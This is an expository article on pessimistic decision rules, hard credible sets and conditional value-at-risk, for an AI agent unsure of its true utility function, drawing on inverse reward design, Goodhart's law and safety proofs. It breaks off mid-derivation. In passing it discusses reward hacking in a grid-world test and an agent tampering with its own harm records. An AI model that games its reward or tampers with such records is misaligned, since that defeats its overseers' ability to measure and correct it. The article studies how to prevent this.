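# Hard credible sets and conditional value-at-risk as worst-case rules under uncertainty about values

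## The problem and the two rules

A utility function assigns each action or outcome a number, higher for better, and in the standard theory of rational choice an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The theory takes this function as given, but an artificial agent has to get it from people, who write it down, demonstrate it or answer questions about it, and rarely convey exactly what they want. The agent can instead keep several candidate functions, give each a probability, and choose actions by considering how badly they could turn out under those candidates. Two rules for doing this have simple definitions but quite different consequences. The hard credible set rule takes an action's lowest utility over a set of admitted candidates and ignores the rest. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which comes from the study of financial risk, keeps every candidate and averages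 the action's utility over the worst part of the probability distribution.

### Why hold a posterior over utility functions

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her design works on dirt and grass, but she doesn't consider any other terrain, so her reward function (the machine-learning term for a utility function) gives lava an arbitrary value. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive in if it takes the function literally.

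Their remedy is to treat the function that Alice wrote as evidence about the function she meant. The robot has to read that evidence in context. In an environment without lava, a function that penalises lava heavily and a function that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. Either would have served Alice equally well, so the fact that she wrote one of them is no reason to rule out the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a probability model. If w is the true function and v the one that Alice wrote, then

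P(v | w) ∝ exp(k × the expected utility, by w, of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment),

where k grows with the designer's presumed skill. Bayes' theorem inverts the model and yields a posterior, a probability distribution over the true function after the evidence. In a simulated grid world, robots that combined this posterior with worst-case planning kept off the lava much better than robots that optimised the written function literally, though every method did worse when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier trained without lava.

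Demonstrations leave a similar uncertainty. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) note in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that infinitely many reward functions usually fit a given set of demonstrations. An agent that watches a person at work can therefore rule out some reward functions, but usually can't narrow them down to one.

A *value hypothesis* is a candidate for the correct utility function. Under hypothesis i, action a has utility u_i(a). The *posterior weight* p_i is the probability the agent assigns to that hypothesis after seeing the evidence, and the weights sum to one.

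### Goodhart's law

An agent that picks the most likely hypothesis and optimises it faces the problem known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

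Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, distinguish four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players, but not quite the best ones. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation leads to situations where the correlation no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a quantity that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent can benefit from gaming the proxy.

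The amount of harm depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how wide a range of actions the agent can search and how extreme their outcomes can be. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value three of the four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains collide, at 0. A proxy assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the crash. The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but an optimiser that can reach all four will choose the crash.

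Cross and colleagues also prove a general result for continuous, bounded worlds. Suppose a test admits only proxies that stay within some tolerance of the true value function on all but a small share of states. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still drives true value to its minimum as optimisation pressure grows. Roughly, they construct this proxy by copying the true value function and adding a very thin spike at its worst point. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists. They concede that the construction is not particularly natural, and they give no probability that training would produce one.

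The size of the errors matters too, especially that of the rare large ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. With normally distributed discrepancies, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true score among the top-scoring options, because those options rank highly mostly due to very large errors.

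### The mixture objection and the calibration reply

An agent with a posterior over utility functions still faces this problem if it maximises the posterior mean, Σ p_i u_i(a), because that mean is itself a single utility function. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning in expectation over a distribution of utility functions is the same as planning with their mean. A narrow posterior and a wide one with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, infer a posterior from several hand-written reward functions, one for each environment, then maximise its mean. They acknowledge that this method disregards uncertainty about the reward.

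In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski objects that a weighted mixture of nearly right functions is itself only nearly right, and nearly right functions are unsafe to optimise hard, so there is no obvious reason to expect the mixture to be safe. It may well be closer to the truth than the functions it combines and tolerate more optimisation before it fails, but that is a difference of degree. Maximising the mean also gives an agent little reason to hedge. A disaster under one hypothesis is acceptable whenever moderate gains under the others outweigh it, and on Demski's first-pass analysis only a weight above one half guarantees a hypothesis any consideration.

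In the discussion under the essay, he imagines an agent that gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one on which only paperclips matter and one on which only staples do. A device that works as both would have value under either hypothesis. But if value is proportional to the number of objects made, and the device takes more than twice the material of a plain paperclip, maximising the posterior mean leads the agent to turn everything into paperclips, which has no value under the staple hypothesis.

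The essay withdraws Demski's earlier advice in *Embedded Agency*, which offers "just use Bayes!" as the cure for regressional Goodhart.

One reply is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an agent whose posterior includes all of its uncertainty cannot do better. The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, analyses an agent that maximises a proxy for utility. Let V(a) be the true utility of action a, and let the agent observe a proxy U(a) that equals V(a) plus an error. For any fixed action, the error averages to zero. But picking the action with the highest U selects for favourable errors as well as for value, so the chosen action is on average worse than its score.

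Suppose the agent instead maximises W(a) = E[V(a) | U], its expectation of true utility given all the information in the proxy. The chosen action a* depends only on U, and W already takes U into account, so W(a*) and V(a*) have the same average. This removes the systematic disappointment, and no other rule that uses the same information has a higher expected true utility. The correction can be drastic. In one of the team's examples, each action's error is normally distributed with a randomly drawn standard deviation, so a very high score mostly indicates a noisy measurement. At very high scores, the expected true utility falls back towards the prior mean, and the calibrated agent passes over the highest-scoring actions.

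The reply is correct, as Demski grants, if the true utility function is a draw from the agent's distribution or if the distribution captures somebody's uncertainty exactly. Expected value is then the right rule, but he doubts that these conditions hold. A calibrated agent's estimates contain no systematic error that it could correct by checking its record, and Bayesian updating alone does not ensure calibration. Strong guarantees usually require at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, an assumption known as *realizability*. This assumption may fail because the agent is a small part of the world it models, and because people may have no exact utility function for any hypothesis to match. The problem is worst for extreme actions, where the agent has had little or no chance to check its estimates.

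Stuart Armstrong, whose claim to have defeated Goodhart's law prompted the essay, answers that the correct utility function can be defined as the output of a specified procedure, which makes it one of the hypotheses by definition if the set of hypotheses is massive enough. Demski accepts that this justifies a kind of realizability but still expects theories that do without it to yield a more robust method. The *AISC team report* is closer to Demski's view. An agent that maximises expected utility under an estimated posterior is still optimising a proxy for the expectation under the ideal posterior, so Goodhart's law applies again at the level of the posterior.

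A theorem from the same debate seems at first to refute the calibration reply. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that receives information about the designer's reward function, builds a proxy from that information, then learns its environment thoroughly and maximises the proxy. They assume that the rewards of different outcomes, or clusters of outcomes, are independent. If each outcome is also unlikely to be attainable, the agent does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance, unless the proxy carries a prohibitive amount of information. Their proof begins with a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the proxy itself, which seems very much like a calibrated posterior mean.

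The resemblance is incomplete because the agent in the theorem forms its expectation from the designer's message alone and never updates it on the environment. In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, ignorant behaviour tends to lead to safe outcomes, so knowing where such behaviour leads is evidence about what is valuable. An agent that also included this evidence in its posterior could expect to do at least as well as the ignorant policy. The calibration reply therefore still holds, but the theorem shows how much worse an agent can do when its posterior leaves out evidence, and any posterior that an engineer can write down will leave some out.

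The case for the mean therefore depends on weights that an agent is unlikely to have exactly right. A pessimistic rule gives up some expected utility, by the agent's own estimate, to depend less on those weights. It still has to use them somewhere, and it cannot protect a value that no hypothesis represents.

### The two rules

The *hard-set rule* begins with a set S of admitted hypotheses. It scores each action by its lowest utility within the set,

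score(a) = the minimum of u_i(a) over all i in S,

and picks the action with the highest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan in this way: their robot draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior, which serves as S, and looks for the trajectory that does best under the worst function in the sample. Once a hypothesis is in S, its posterior weight has no further influence.

CVaR has one parameter, the *tail mass* α, which is above 0 and at most 1. For each action, the agent ranks the hypotheses from lowest utility to highest, goes up the ranking until their weights add up to α, and takes the weighted average of those utilities. If the last hypothesis would push the total past α, only the part of its weight needed to reach α counts. The agent picks the action with the highest average. (An equivalent definition has an adversary who may raise each hypothesis's weight by a factor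 of at most 1/α.) The ranking can differ between actions, so a hypothesis can be at the bottom for one action and at the top for another. At α = 1 the average is the posterior mean, and smaller values of α make the rule more cautious.

Brown and colleagues used CVaR to interpolate between planning for the worst reward function, which they consider overly conservative, and planning for the mean. They count the level from the other end, so their 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05. They also explain why the last hypothesis has to be partially counted. The simpler definition of CVaR, as the average of everything at or below a cut-off, works only when no single value has positive probability, and posteriors over reward functions usually assign positive probability to each of a finite list of hypotheses.

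The hard-set rule selects a set of hypotheses in advance and scores each action by its value under the worst hypothesis for that action in the set, regardless of that hypothesis's weight. CVaR excludes no hypothesis in advance. It scores each action by its average value over the fraction α of total weight on which that action does worst, so each hypothesis affects the score in proportion to its weight within that fraction, and hypotheses outside it have no effect.

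### An example with four hypotheses

Suppose an agent has four value hypotheses, H1 to H4, with posterior weights 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, and three available actions. *Cautious* has a utility of 2 under every hypothesis. *Mixed* does fairly well under H1 and H2 and poorly under H3 and H4. *Bold* is the best action under H1, H2 and H3, which together have 97% of the posterior weight, but is disastrous under H4. The numbers are invented. H4 corresponds roughly to the reward function that penalises lava.

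| | Cautious | Mixed | Bold | Action picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility under H1 (weight 0.60) | 2 | 6 | 10 | |
| Utility under H2 (weight 0.25) | 2 | 4 | 8 | |
| Utility under H3 (weight 0.12) | 2 | −1 | 5 | |
| Utility under H4 (weight 0.03) | 2 | 0 | −20 | |
| Posterior mean | 2 | 4.48 | 8 | Bold |
| Minimum over H1 to H3 | 2 | −1 | 5 | Bold |
| Minimum over H1 to H4 | 2 | −1 | −20 | Cautious |
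| CVaR at α = 0.10 | 2 | −1 | −2.5 | Cautious |
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | 2 | 1.12 | 3.2 | Bold |

The posterior mean picks Bold. The hard-set rule picks Bold if S leaves out H4 and Cautious if S includes it. CVaR picks Cautious at α = 0.10 and Bold at α = 0.25. No rule in the table picks Mixed.

These results assume that the four hypotheses share a zero and a unit. The choice of zero doesn't affect how the posterior mean ranks actions, because adding a constant to all of one hypothesis's utilities changes every action's mean by the same amount. But it can affect the ranking under a worst-case rule. If we measure each hypothesis's utilities from the value it gives Bold, for instance, the minimum over all four becomes −8 for Cautious, −6 for Mixed and 0 for Bold. The hard-set rule then switches from Cautious to Bold, even though the hypotheses still imply the same things about the merits of the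 actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem with their robot and tried several reference points. Measuring rewards from the average behaviour in the training environment worked best in their tests. They attributed this to the similarity between the training and test environments, and expected the right reference point to vary by situation.

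## How a hard set admits or excludes a hypothesis

In the four-hypothesis example, the hard-set rule's choice between Bold and Cautious depends on whether S includes H4. Several tests can determine this, and they can give different results for the same posterior.

### Tests on posterior weight

The coverage test ranks the hypotheses by weight and admits them from the top until their total passes a required level, the *coverage* β. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use it to define a pessimistic agent. Their hypotheses are models of how the world behaves and what rewards it pays, but the test needs only the weights, so it works for value hypotheses too. If the hypotheses are numbered from the heaviest down, S contains the first k of them, where k is the smallest number for which

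p_1 + … + p_k > β.

The agent then follows the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst model in S. In the example, the running totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.97 and 1. At β = 0.95, the test stops at H3 and the agent picks Bold. Once β reaches 0.97, H4 enters S and the agent picks Cautious.

A simpler test compares each hypothesis with the favourite. It admits hypothesis i if

p_i ≥ c × the largest weight,

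for some fraction c. At c = 1/10 the threshold in the example is 0.06, so H3 passes and H4 fails. H4 enters when c is 0.05 or lower. This test sets no target for how much of the posterior S must contain, and it can differ sharply from the coverage test when no hypothesis stands out. With a thousand equally probable hypotheses, it admits all of them at any c. The coverage test at β = 0.95 admits 951, and an arbitrary rule for breaking ties decides which 49 stay out.

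Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm. They take the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, so they need a test of plausibility. With the theories ranked by weight, the n-th theory passes if

p_n ≥ q × (p_1 + … + p_n).

The test compares a theory's weight with a running total, which sums the weights of that theory and every theory ranked above it. In the example, the ratio of weight to running total is 1 for H1, 0.29 for H2, 0.12 for H3 and 0.03 for H4, so the test excludes H4 at q = 0.05. When q = c, this test is at least as strict as the comparison with the leader, because the running total is never smaller than the largest weight. It admits every theory whose weight is at least q, since the running total never exceeds 1.

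### A test on likelihood

The economists Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, model people who have too little information to settle on a single probability distribution. Such a person holds several theories of how the data came about and discards those that explain the data much worse than the best one. Applied to value hypotheses, the test admits hypothesis i if

P(evidence | i) ≥ r × the largest P(evidence | j) over all hypotheses j.

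A hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times this likelihood, so if the four hypotheses have equal priors, the test agrees with the comparison to the leader. H4's likelihood is one twentieth of H1's, which is below r = 1/10, so H4 stays out of the set.

Suppose instead that the agent started with weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, and then saw evidence that was equally probable under all four hypotheses. The posterior is the same as before, but the four likelihoods are now equal, so the likelihood test admits H4 at every value of r. That test excludes a hypothesis only if the evidence counts against it, while the tests on posterior weight can also exclude one because its prior weight was low.

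Ignoring the prior is an advantage if the prior was a guess, but a drawback if the list contains contrived hypotheses. A function that fits everything the agent has seen, but gives a terrible value to any untried action, passes the likelihood test however far-fetched it is, and only a low prior could exclude it.

### The minimum over posterior samples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set no threshold, since their robot's S is a random sample from the posterior. With N samples, a hypothesis with posterior weight p is in S with probability

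1 − (1 − p)^N.

For H4 this probability is 0.26 with 10 samples, 0.78 with 50 and 0.95 with 100. A robot that plans with 50 samples therefore picks Cautious about 78% of the time and Bold the other 22%, even though the posterior and the actions are the same each time.

The number of samples also sets the level of caution, whether or not the engineer intends it to. More samples make an estimated average more accurate, but they change a worst-case rule, because a larger sample is more likely to include improbable hypotheses. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 has a 5% chance of entering a set of 50 and a 63% chance of entering a set of 1,000. As the number of samples grows without limit, the rule approaches the minimum over every hypothesis with positive weight.

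Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of taking the minimum. One finds a single worst function for the whole route. The other finds the worst function separately at each step, so one sample can supply the penalty for grass and another the penalty for lava. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, and it proved substantially more robust. The researchers suspect this is because the route-wide minimum depends on one sampled function being bad on every kind of terrain at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each sampled function has a 10% chance of heavily penalising one terrain and an independent 10% chance of heavily penalising another. A set of 50 samples will almost certainly contain at least one function that penalises the first terrain and at least one that penalises the second, but it has only about a 40% chance of containing a single function that penalises both.

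*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this kind of planning as a search for actions whose reward varies little across the sampled reward functions. Maximizing the minimum reward is slightly different, because an action worth 5 under half of the samples and 100 under the rest beats an action worth 4 under all of them, even though its reward varies more.

The 2017 experiment used a grid world called Lavaland, with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. There were four conditions:

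- **Side effects.** The robot could identify every terrain, including lava, but the training map gave no evidence about how bad lava was.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot had two sensors that agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer, who valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of those three terrains.
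- **Classifier.** The designer trained a classifier on the three known terrains and attached the same values to its output.

Worst-case planning avoided lava reliably in the first two conditions and did about as well with raw observations. The classifier condition was harder because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target.

These results provide little evidence about a hypothesis like H4. Functions that penalised lava were about as probable as the one the designer wrote, so even a modest sample would contain some of them. H4 represents a danger with low posterior probability, so whether a sample includes it depends much more on the sample's size.

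### Dividing a hypothesis

Suppose someone replaces H1 with 30 hypotheses of weight 0.02, each of which gives Cautious, Mixed and Bold the same utilities as H1. The copies might differ in the utilities they give to unavailable actions. The agent's opinion of the three available actions hasn't changed, but the ranking by weight now begins with H2, H3 and H4, and the copies of H1 come last.

At β = 0.95, the coverage test admits H2, H3, H4 and 28 copies of H1, which brings the total past 0.95. Bold's score falls from 5 to −20, and Cautious wins. The comparison with the leader now admits H4, which has 3% of the weight, but excludes H1, which has 60% across its copies. H2 is now the leader with 0.25, so at c = 1/10 the threshold is 0.025. H4 passes with 0.03, and every copy of H1 fails with 0.02. Bengio and colleagues' test has the same weakness. At q = 0.05, it admits H4, whose ratio to the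 running total rises from 0.03 to 0.075, but excludes the first copy of H1, whose ratio is 0.048.

| Test | S before the split | Action picked | S after the split | Action picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, β = 0.95 | H1, H2, H3 | Bold | H2, H3, H4, 28 copies of H1 | Cautious |
| Share of leading weight, c = 1/10 | H1, H2, H3 | Bold | H2, H3, H4 | Cautious |
| Share of running total, q = 0.05 | H1, H2, H3 | Bold | H2, H3, H4 | Cautious |
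| Relative likelihood, r = 1/10, equal priors before the split | H1, H2, H3 | Bold | H2, H3, 30 copies of H1 | Bold |
| 50 posterior samples | H4 included with probability 0.78 | Cautious in 78% of cases | H4 included with probability 0.78 | Cautious in 78% of cases |

Splitting H1 into copies doesn't change the result of the likelihood test, provided the copies make the same predictions about the evidence, because the split divides H1's prior weight but leaves each copy with H1's full likelihood. The split doesn't affect sampling either, because each draw still has a 3% chance of being H4. CVaR also gives every action the same score before and after the split.

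One could merge all hypotheses that agree about the available actions before applying a test. This removes exact copies, but 30 slightly different versions of H1 would remain. To merge those too, the engineer would need a tolerance for treating two hypotheses as the same, and the choice of tolerance could change the set. Near-copies are likely in practice because people tend to describe what they know well in more detail. An engineer who lists many variants of ordinary preferences and a single catastrophic hypothesis raises the catastrophic one in the ranking without changing its probability.

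The continuous version of the problem concerns parametrisation, the choice of numbers that describe a hypothesis. Reward functions often have continuous parameters, so no single function has positive probability. The usual counterpart of the coverage test is then the *highest-density region*, which consists of all points whose posterior density exceeds a cut-off chosen to give the region probability β.

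Suppose the penalty w for crossing a patch of lava has posterior density e^(−w) for w > 0. This density falls steadily, so the 95% region runs from 0 to 3.0. Describing the same penalty by its logarithm, x = ln w, multiplies the density by w, which lowers the density of very small penalties relative to larger ones. The 95% region then covers penalties from about 0.04 to 4.8.

The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose that, before the penalty, crossing the lava scores 4 points more than going round. With the worst admitted penalty, crossing scores 1 point more than going round under the first description and 0.8 points less under the second. The robot therefore crosses only under the first description, even though both engineers have the same beliefs about lava.

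For a single parameter, the simplest fix is to cut off the same probability from each end. Removing 2.5% from each end leaves penalties from 0.03 to 3.7 under either description, because taking logarithms preserves their order. This doesn't extend easily to reward functions with several parameters, which have no natural order from lowest to highest.

A more general repair ranks points by the ratio of the posterior density to a reference density. A change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio and the region stay the same. If the reference is the prior, the ratio is proportional to the likelihood, and the ranking matches the one in Epstein and Schneider's test. But the region depends on which reference someone chooses.

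One can also rank each candidate function by its posterior-weighted average discrepancy from the others and admit those with the smallest averages. The result doesn't depend on the parametrisation if the discrepancy compares the behaviour that is best under each function. However, measuring how much a difference in behaviour matters requires a standard of value, which is what the agent is uncertain about.

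### Keeping the true hypothesis in the set

As evidence arrives, the weights change and hypotheses enter or leave S. Epstein and Schneider repeat their test after every observation, so a discarded hypothesis can return. They illustrate this with a series of urns, each holding five balls. A coin toss fixes the colour of one ball for the whole series, and someone replaces the other four before each draw in a way the observer doesn't understand. After five draws, three of them black, an observer who uses r = 0.1 puts the probability that the fixed ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. In one of their simulated sequences, this range narrows during a run of black balls and widens again after a single white ball.

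They also prove that in the long run the surviving theories agree on the fixed feature, provided that one value of it explains the data better than every other value. Value hypotheses may not meet this condition. If the agent never receives evidence about lava, a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it will always fit the data equally well.

Eventual agreement also helps little if the agent does something irreversible while the true hypothesis is outside S. A stronger guarantee would be that the true hypothesis is always in S. Cohen and Hutter obtain such a guarantee from a short argument about the true hypothesis's posterior weight, as do Bengio and colleagues.

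Write p*_t for that weight after t observations, and let W_t = 1/p*_t, so that W rises when the truth loses weight. Bayes' theorem multiplies p*_t by the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the new observation z, divided by the probability that the agent's whole mixture of hypotheses gave to it. Therefore

W_{t+1} = W_t × (mixture probability of z) / (true probability of z).

The average of W_{t+1} is the sum of its values for each possible z, each multiplied by the true probability of z. The true probabilities cancel, which leaves W_t times the sum of the mixture's probabilities over the observations that can occur. That sum is at most 1, so the average of W_{t+1} is at most W_t. This makes W a *supermartingale*, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value.

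A result known as Ville's inequality limits how far such a process can climb. If W is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is not expected to rise. If the price had more than a δ chance of reaching 1/δ times what the investor paid, then buying the share and selling at that price would make a profit on average, which is impossible. In terms of the original weight, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

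p*_t ≥ δ × p*_0 at every time t.

So a test that admits every hypothesis whose weight is at least δ × p*_0 keeps the truth in S throughout with this probability. The coverage test admits all these hypotheses when 1 − β is at most δ × p*_0, the comparison with the leader when c is at most that value, and Bengio and colleagues' test when q is below it. For the likelihood test, the same reasoning applies to each rival of the truth separately, so with M rivals a threshold of δ/M is enough. Sampling offers no comparable guarantee, because a robot that draws a new sample at every step has a new chance to miss the truth each time.

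These thresholds are very low. For a true hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.03 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the floor is 0.0015. The agent then needs a coverage of 99.85%, which would admit H4 in the example and lead the agent to choose Cautious. The floor cannot be much higher in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories, where a misleading first observation has probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under its rival. Both theories predict fair coin tosses after that. If the misleading observation occurs, the true theory's weight drops almost to the floor and stays there.

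The argument also requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. The weight of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often, so a coverage test would keep dropping and readmitting each one.

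When the conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm given by any theory in S, whatever the action and however the evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no hard set. It multiplies each theory's probability of harm by its weight, takes the largest product, and divides it by the floor, δ × p*_0. This bound is often useless because it can exceed 1, the maximum for any probability. For example, if the floor is 0.0015, a theory with a weight of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.5 pushes the bound above 3.

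They tested the hard set as a filter on actions in a simulated game with ten options and up to 25 turns. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward of each option. To represent a conflict between the user's goal and safety, the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The filter rejected an option if some theory in S gave it too high a probability of explosion. With q near 1, the filter rejected few options and explosions were frequent. With q near 0, it rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of q, it performed much like a filter that used the posterior average, sometimes a little better or a little worse.

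The average had an advantage in this game because the program drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The agent's posterior was therefore calibrated, which is the condition under which the calibration reply favours the mean. The guarantee is also demanding in this game. Each of the 1,024 possible lists has a prior weight of about 0.001, so a failure probability of 0.05 requires q below about 0.00005.

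### The protective role of false hypotheses

Keeping the true hypothesis in S protects the agent from underestimating a danger that this hypothesis implies. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem also depends on keeping certain false hypotheses in S.

Let μ be the true model of the world, and let E be an event that has never happened, perhaps a catastrophe that nobody has described to the agent. Cohen and Hutter consider a false model, μ_E, that agrees with μ until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Because both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes before E, the ratio of μ_E's weight to μ's weight stays at its initial value, c_E. Multiplying the floor under μ's weight by c_E therefore gives a floor under μ_E's weight.

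If β is high enough to keep μ_E in S, any plan that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value. If no such plan exists, it hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × the prior weight of μ),

the agent never causes E for the first time.

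The agent needs no definition of E, but its list must contain the matching μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by giving the agent every model within some limit on computing time and memory, which makes it intractable in general. The coverage β must also be very close to 1. If μ has a prior weight of 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, then β = 0.9999 gives a probability of at least 0.9, but β = 0.99 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the posterior after that period could serve as a new prior with much more weight on μ.

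A similar pair of hypotheses arises when the agent learns about harm from records. One is that the signal means harm has occurred, and the other is that it means only that someone or something has recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues observe that no evidence can distinguish the two while the recording works. If the recording fails, the data come from the faulty record and favour the wrong hypothesis. With a low enough q, S very probably contains both hypotheses until the first failure. If tampering with the record is harmful under the first hypothesis, the agent can avoid tampering before it has ever happened.

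The theorem applies to welcome events as well as catastrophes, because the proof doesn't require E to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their robot, which would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Cohen and Hutter again use the mentor to address this. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and it defers if the sampled mentor would do sufficiently better than its own worst-case plan. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

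The agent can even outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. It can do this because it observes its reward at every step, which an agent unsure of its own utility function cannot do.

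## How CVaR reweights the posterior

CVaR uses the posterior weight of each hypothesis to limit its influence on the worst case, not to decide whether to admit it. An adversary replaces the posterior weights p_i with new weights q_i that make the action look as bad as possible. The new weights must sum to one, and no q_i may exceed p_i/α, where the factor 1/α is called the *density cap*. At α = 0.10, the adversary can make a hypothesis up to ten times as probable as the agent believes it to be, but must take the extra weight from other hypotheses.

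### The adversary's solution

The claim to prove is that

CVaR of action a = the minimum of Σ q_i u_i(a), where 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and Σ q_i = 1.

Number the hypotheses from worst to best for the action, so that u_1(a) ≤ u_2(a) ≤ … ≤ u_n(a), and let k be the first position at which the running total p_1 + … + p_k reaches α. The adversary raises the worst hypothesis to its cap, then the next worst, and continues until the new weights sum to one. This gives the weights q*, where

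- q*_i = p_i/α for i < k,
- q*_k = 1 − (p_1 + … + p_{k−1})/α,
- q*_i = 0 for i > k.

The action's average utility under q* is its average over the worst α of the posterior, with hypothesis k counted only as far as needed. That is the ranking definition of CVaR, so it remains to show that no other permitted weights give a lower average. Let q be any permitted weights. Since q and q* both sum to one, subtracting u_k(a) from every utility leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged:

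Σ q_i u_i(a) − Σ q*_i u_i(a) = Σ (q_i − q*_i)(u_i(a) − u_k(a)).

No term on the right is negative. For i < k, q*_i is at its cap and u_i(a) is at most u_k(a), so neither factor is positive and their product is at least zero. For i > k, q*_i is zero and u_i(a) is at least u_k(a), so neither factor is negative. At i = k, the second factor is zero. The average under q is therefore at least as high as the average under q*.

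In the four-hypothesis example, the adversary's weights are as follows.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | |
| Cap at α = 0.10 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | |
| Weights against Bold | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
| Weights against Mixed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cap at α = 0.25 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | |
| Weights against Bold | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
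| Weights against Mixed | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.12 |

At α = 0.10, the adversary's worst case for Bold puts 0.3 of the weight on H4, which is the most H4's cap allows, and the other 0.7 on H3, the next worst. Bold therefore scores 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 5 = −2.5. Mixed does worst under H3, whose cap is above 1, so the adversary puts all the weight there. Cautious scores 2 under any weighting.

In these calculations, u_i(a) is already an average over any chance events that follow the action, so the adversary can reweight hypotheses but not those events. An agent could instead apply CVaR to the final outcome. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that is unsure how its environment behaves. They prove that a single limit then applies to both kinds of uncertainty. The factor by which the adversary raises a model's probability,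 multiplied by the factor by which it raises the probability of any sequence of events under that model, cannot exceed 1/α. At α = 0.10, an adversary that makes a model five times as probable can at most double the probability of a run of bad events under that model.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

Ranking the hypotheses is easy for one action, but an agent searching a large space of plans would have to repeat this for each plan. A second formula for CVaR avoids the repetition. The adversary's problem is a *linear program* (it minimises a linear expression under linear constraints), and every linear program has a dual problem with the same optimal value.

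To find the dual, attach a number t to the constraint that the weights sum to one, and a number y_i ≥ 0 to each cap. Adding these terms to the adversary's objective gives

Σ q_i u_i(a) + t(1 − Σ q_i) + Σ y_i(q_i − p_i/α)

= t − (1/α) Σ p_i y_i + Σ q_i(u_i(a) − t + y_i).

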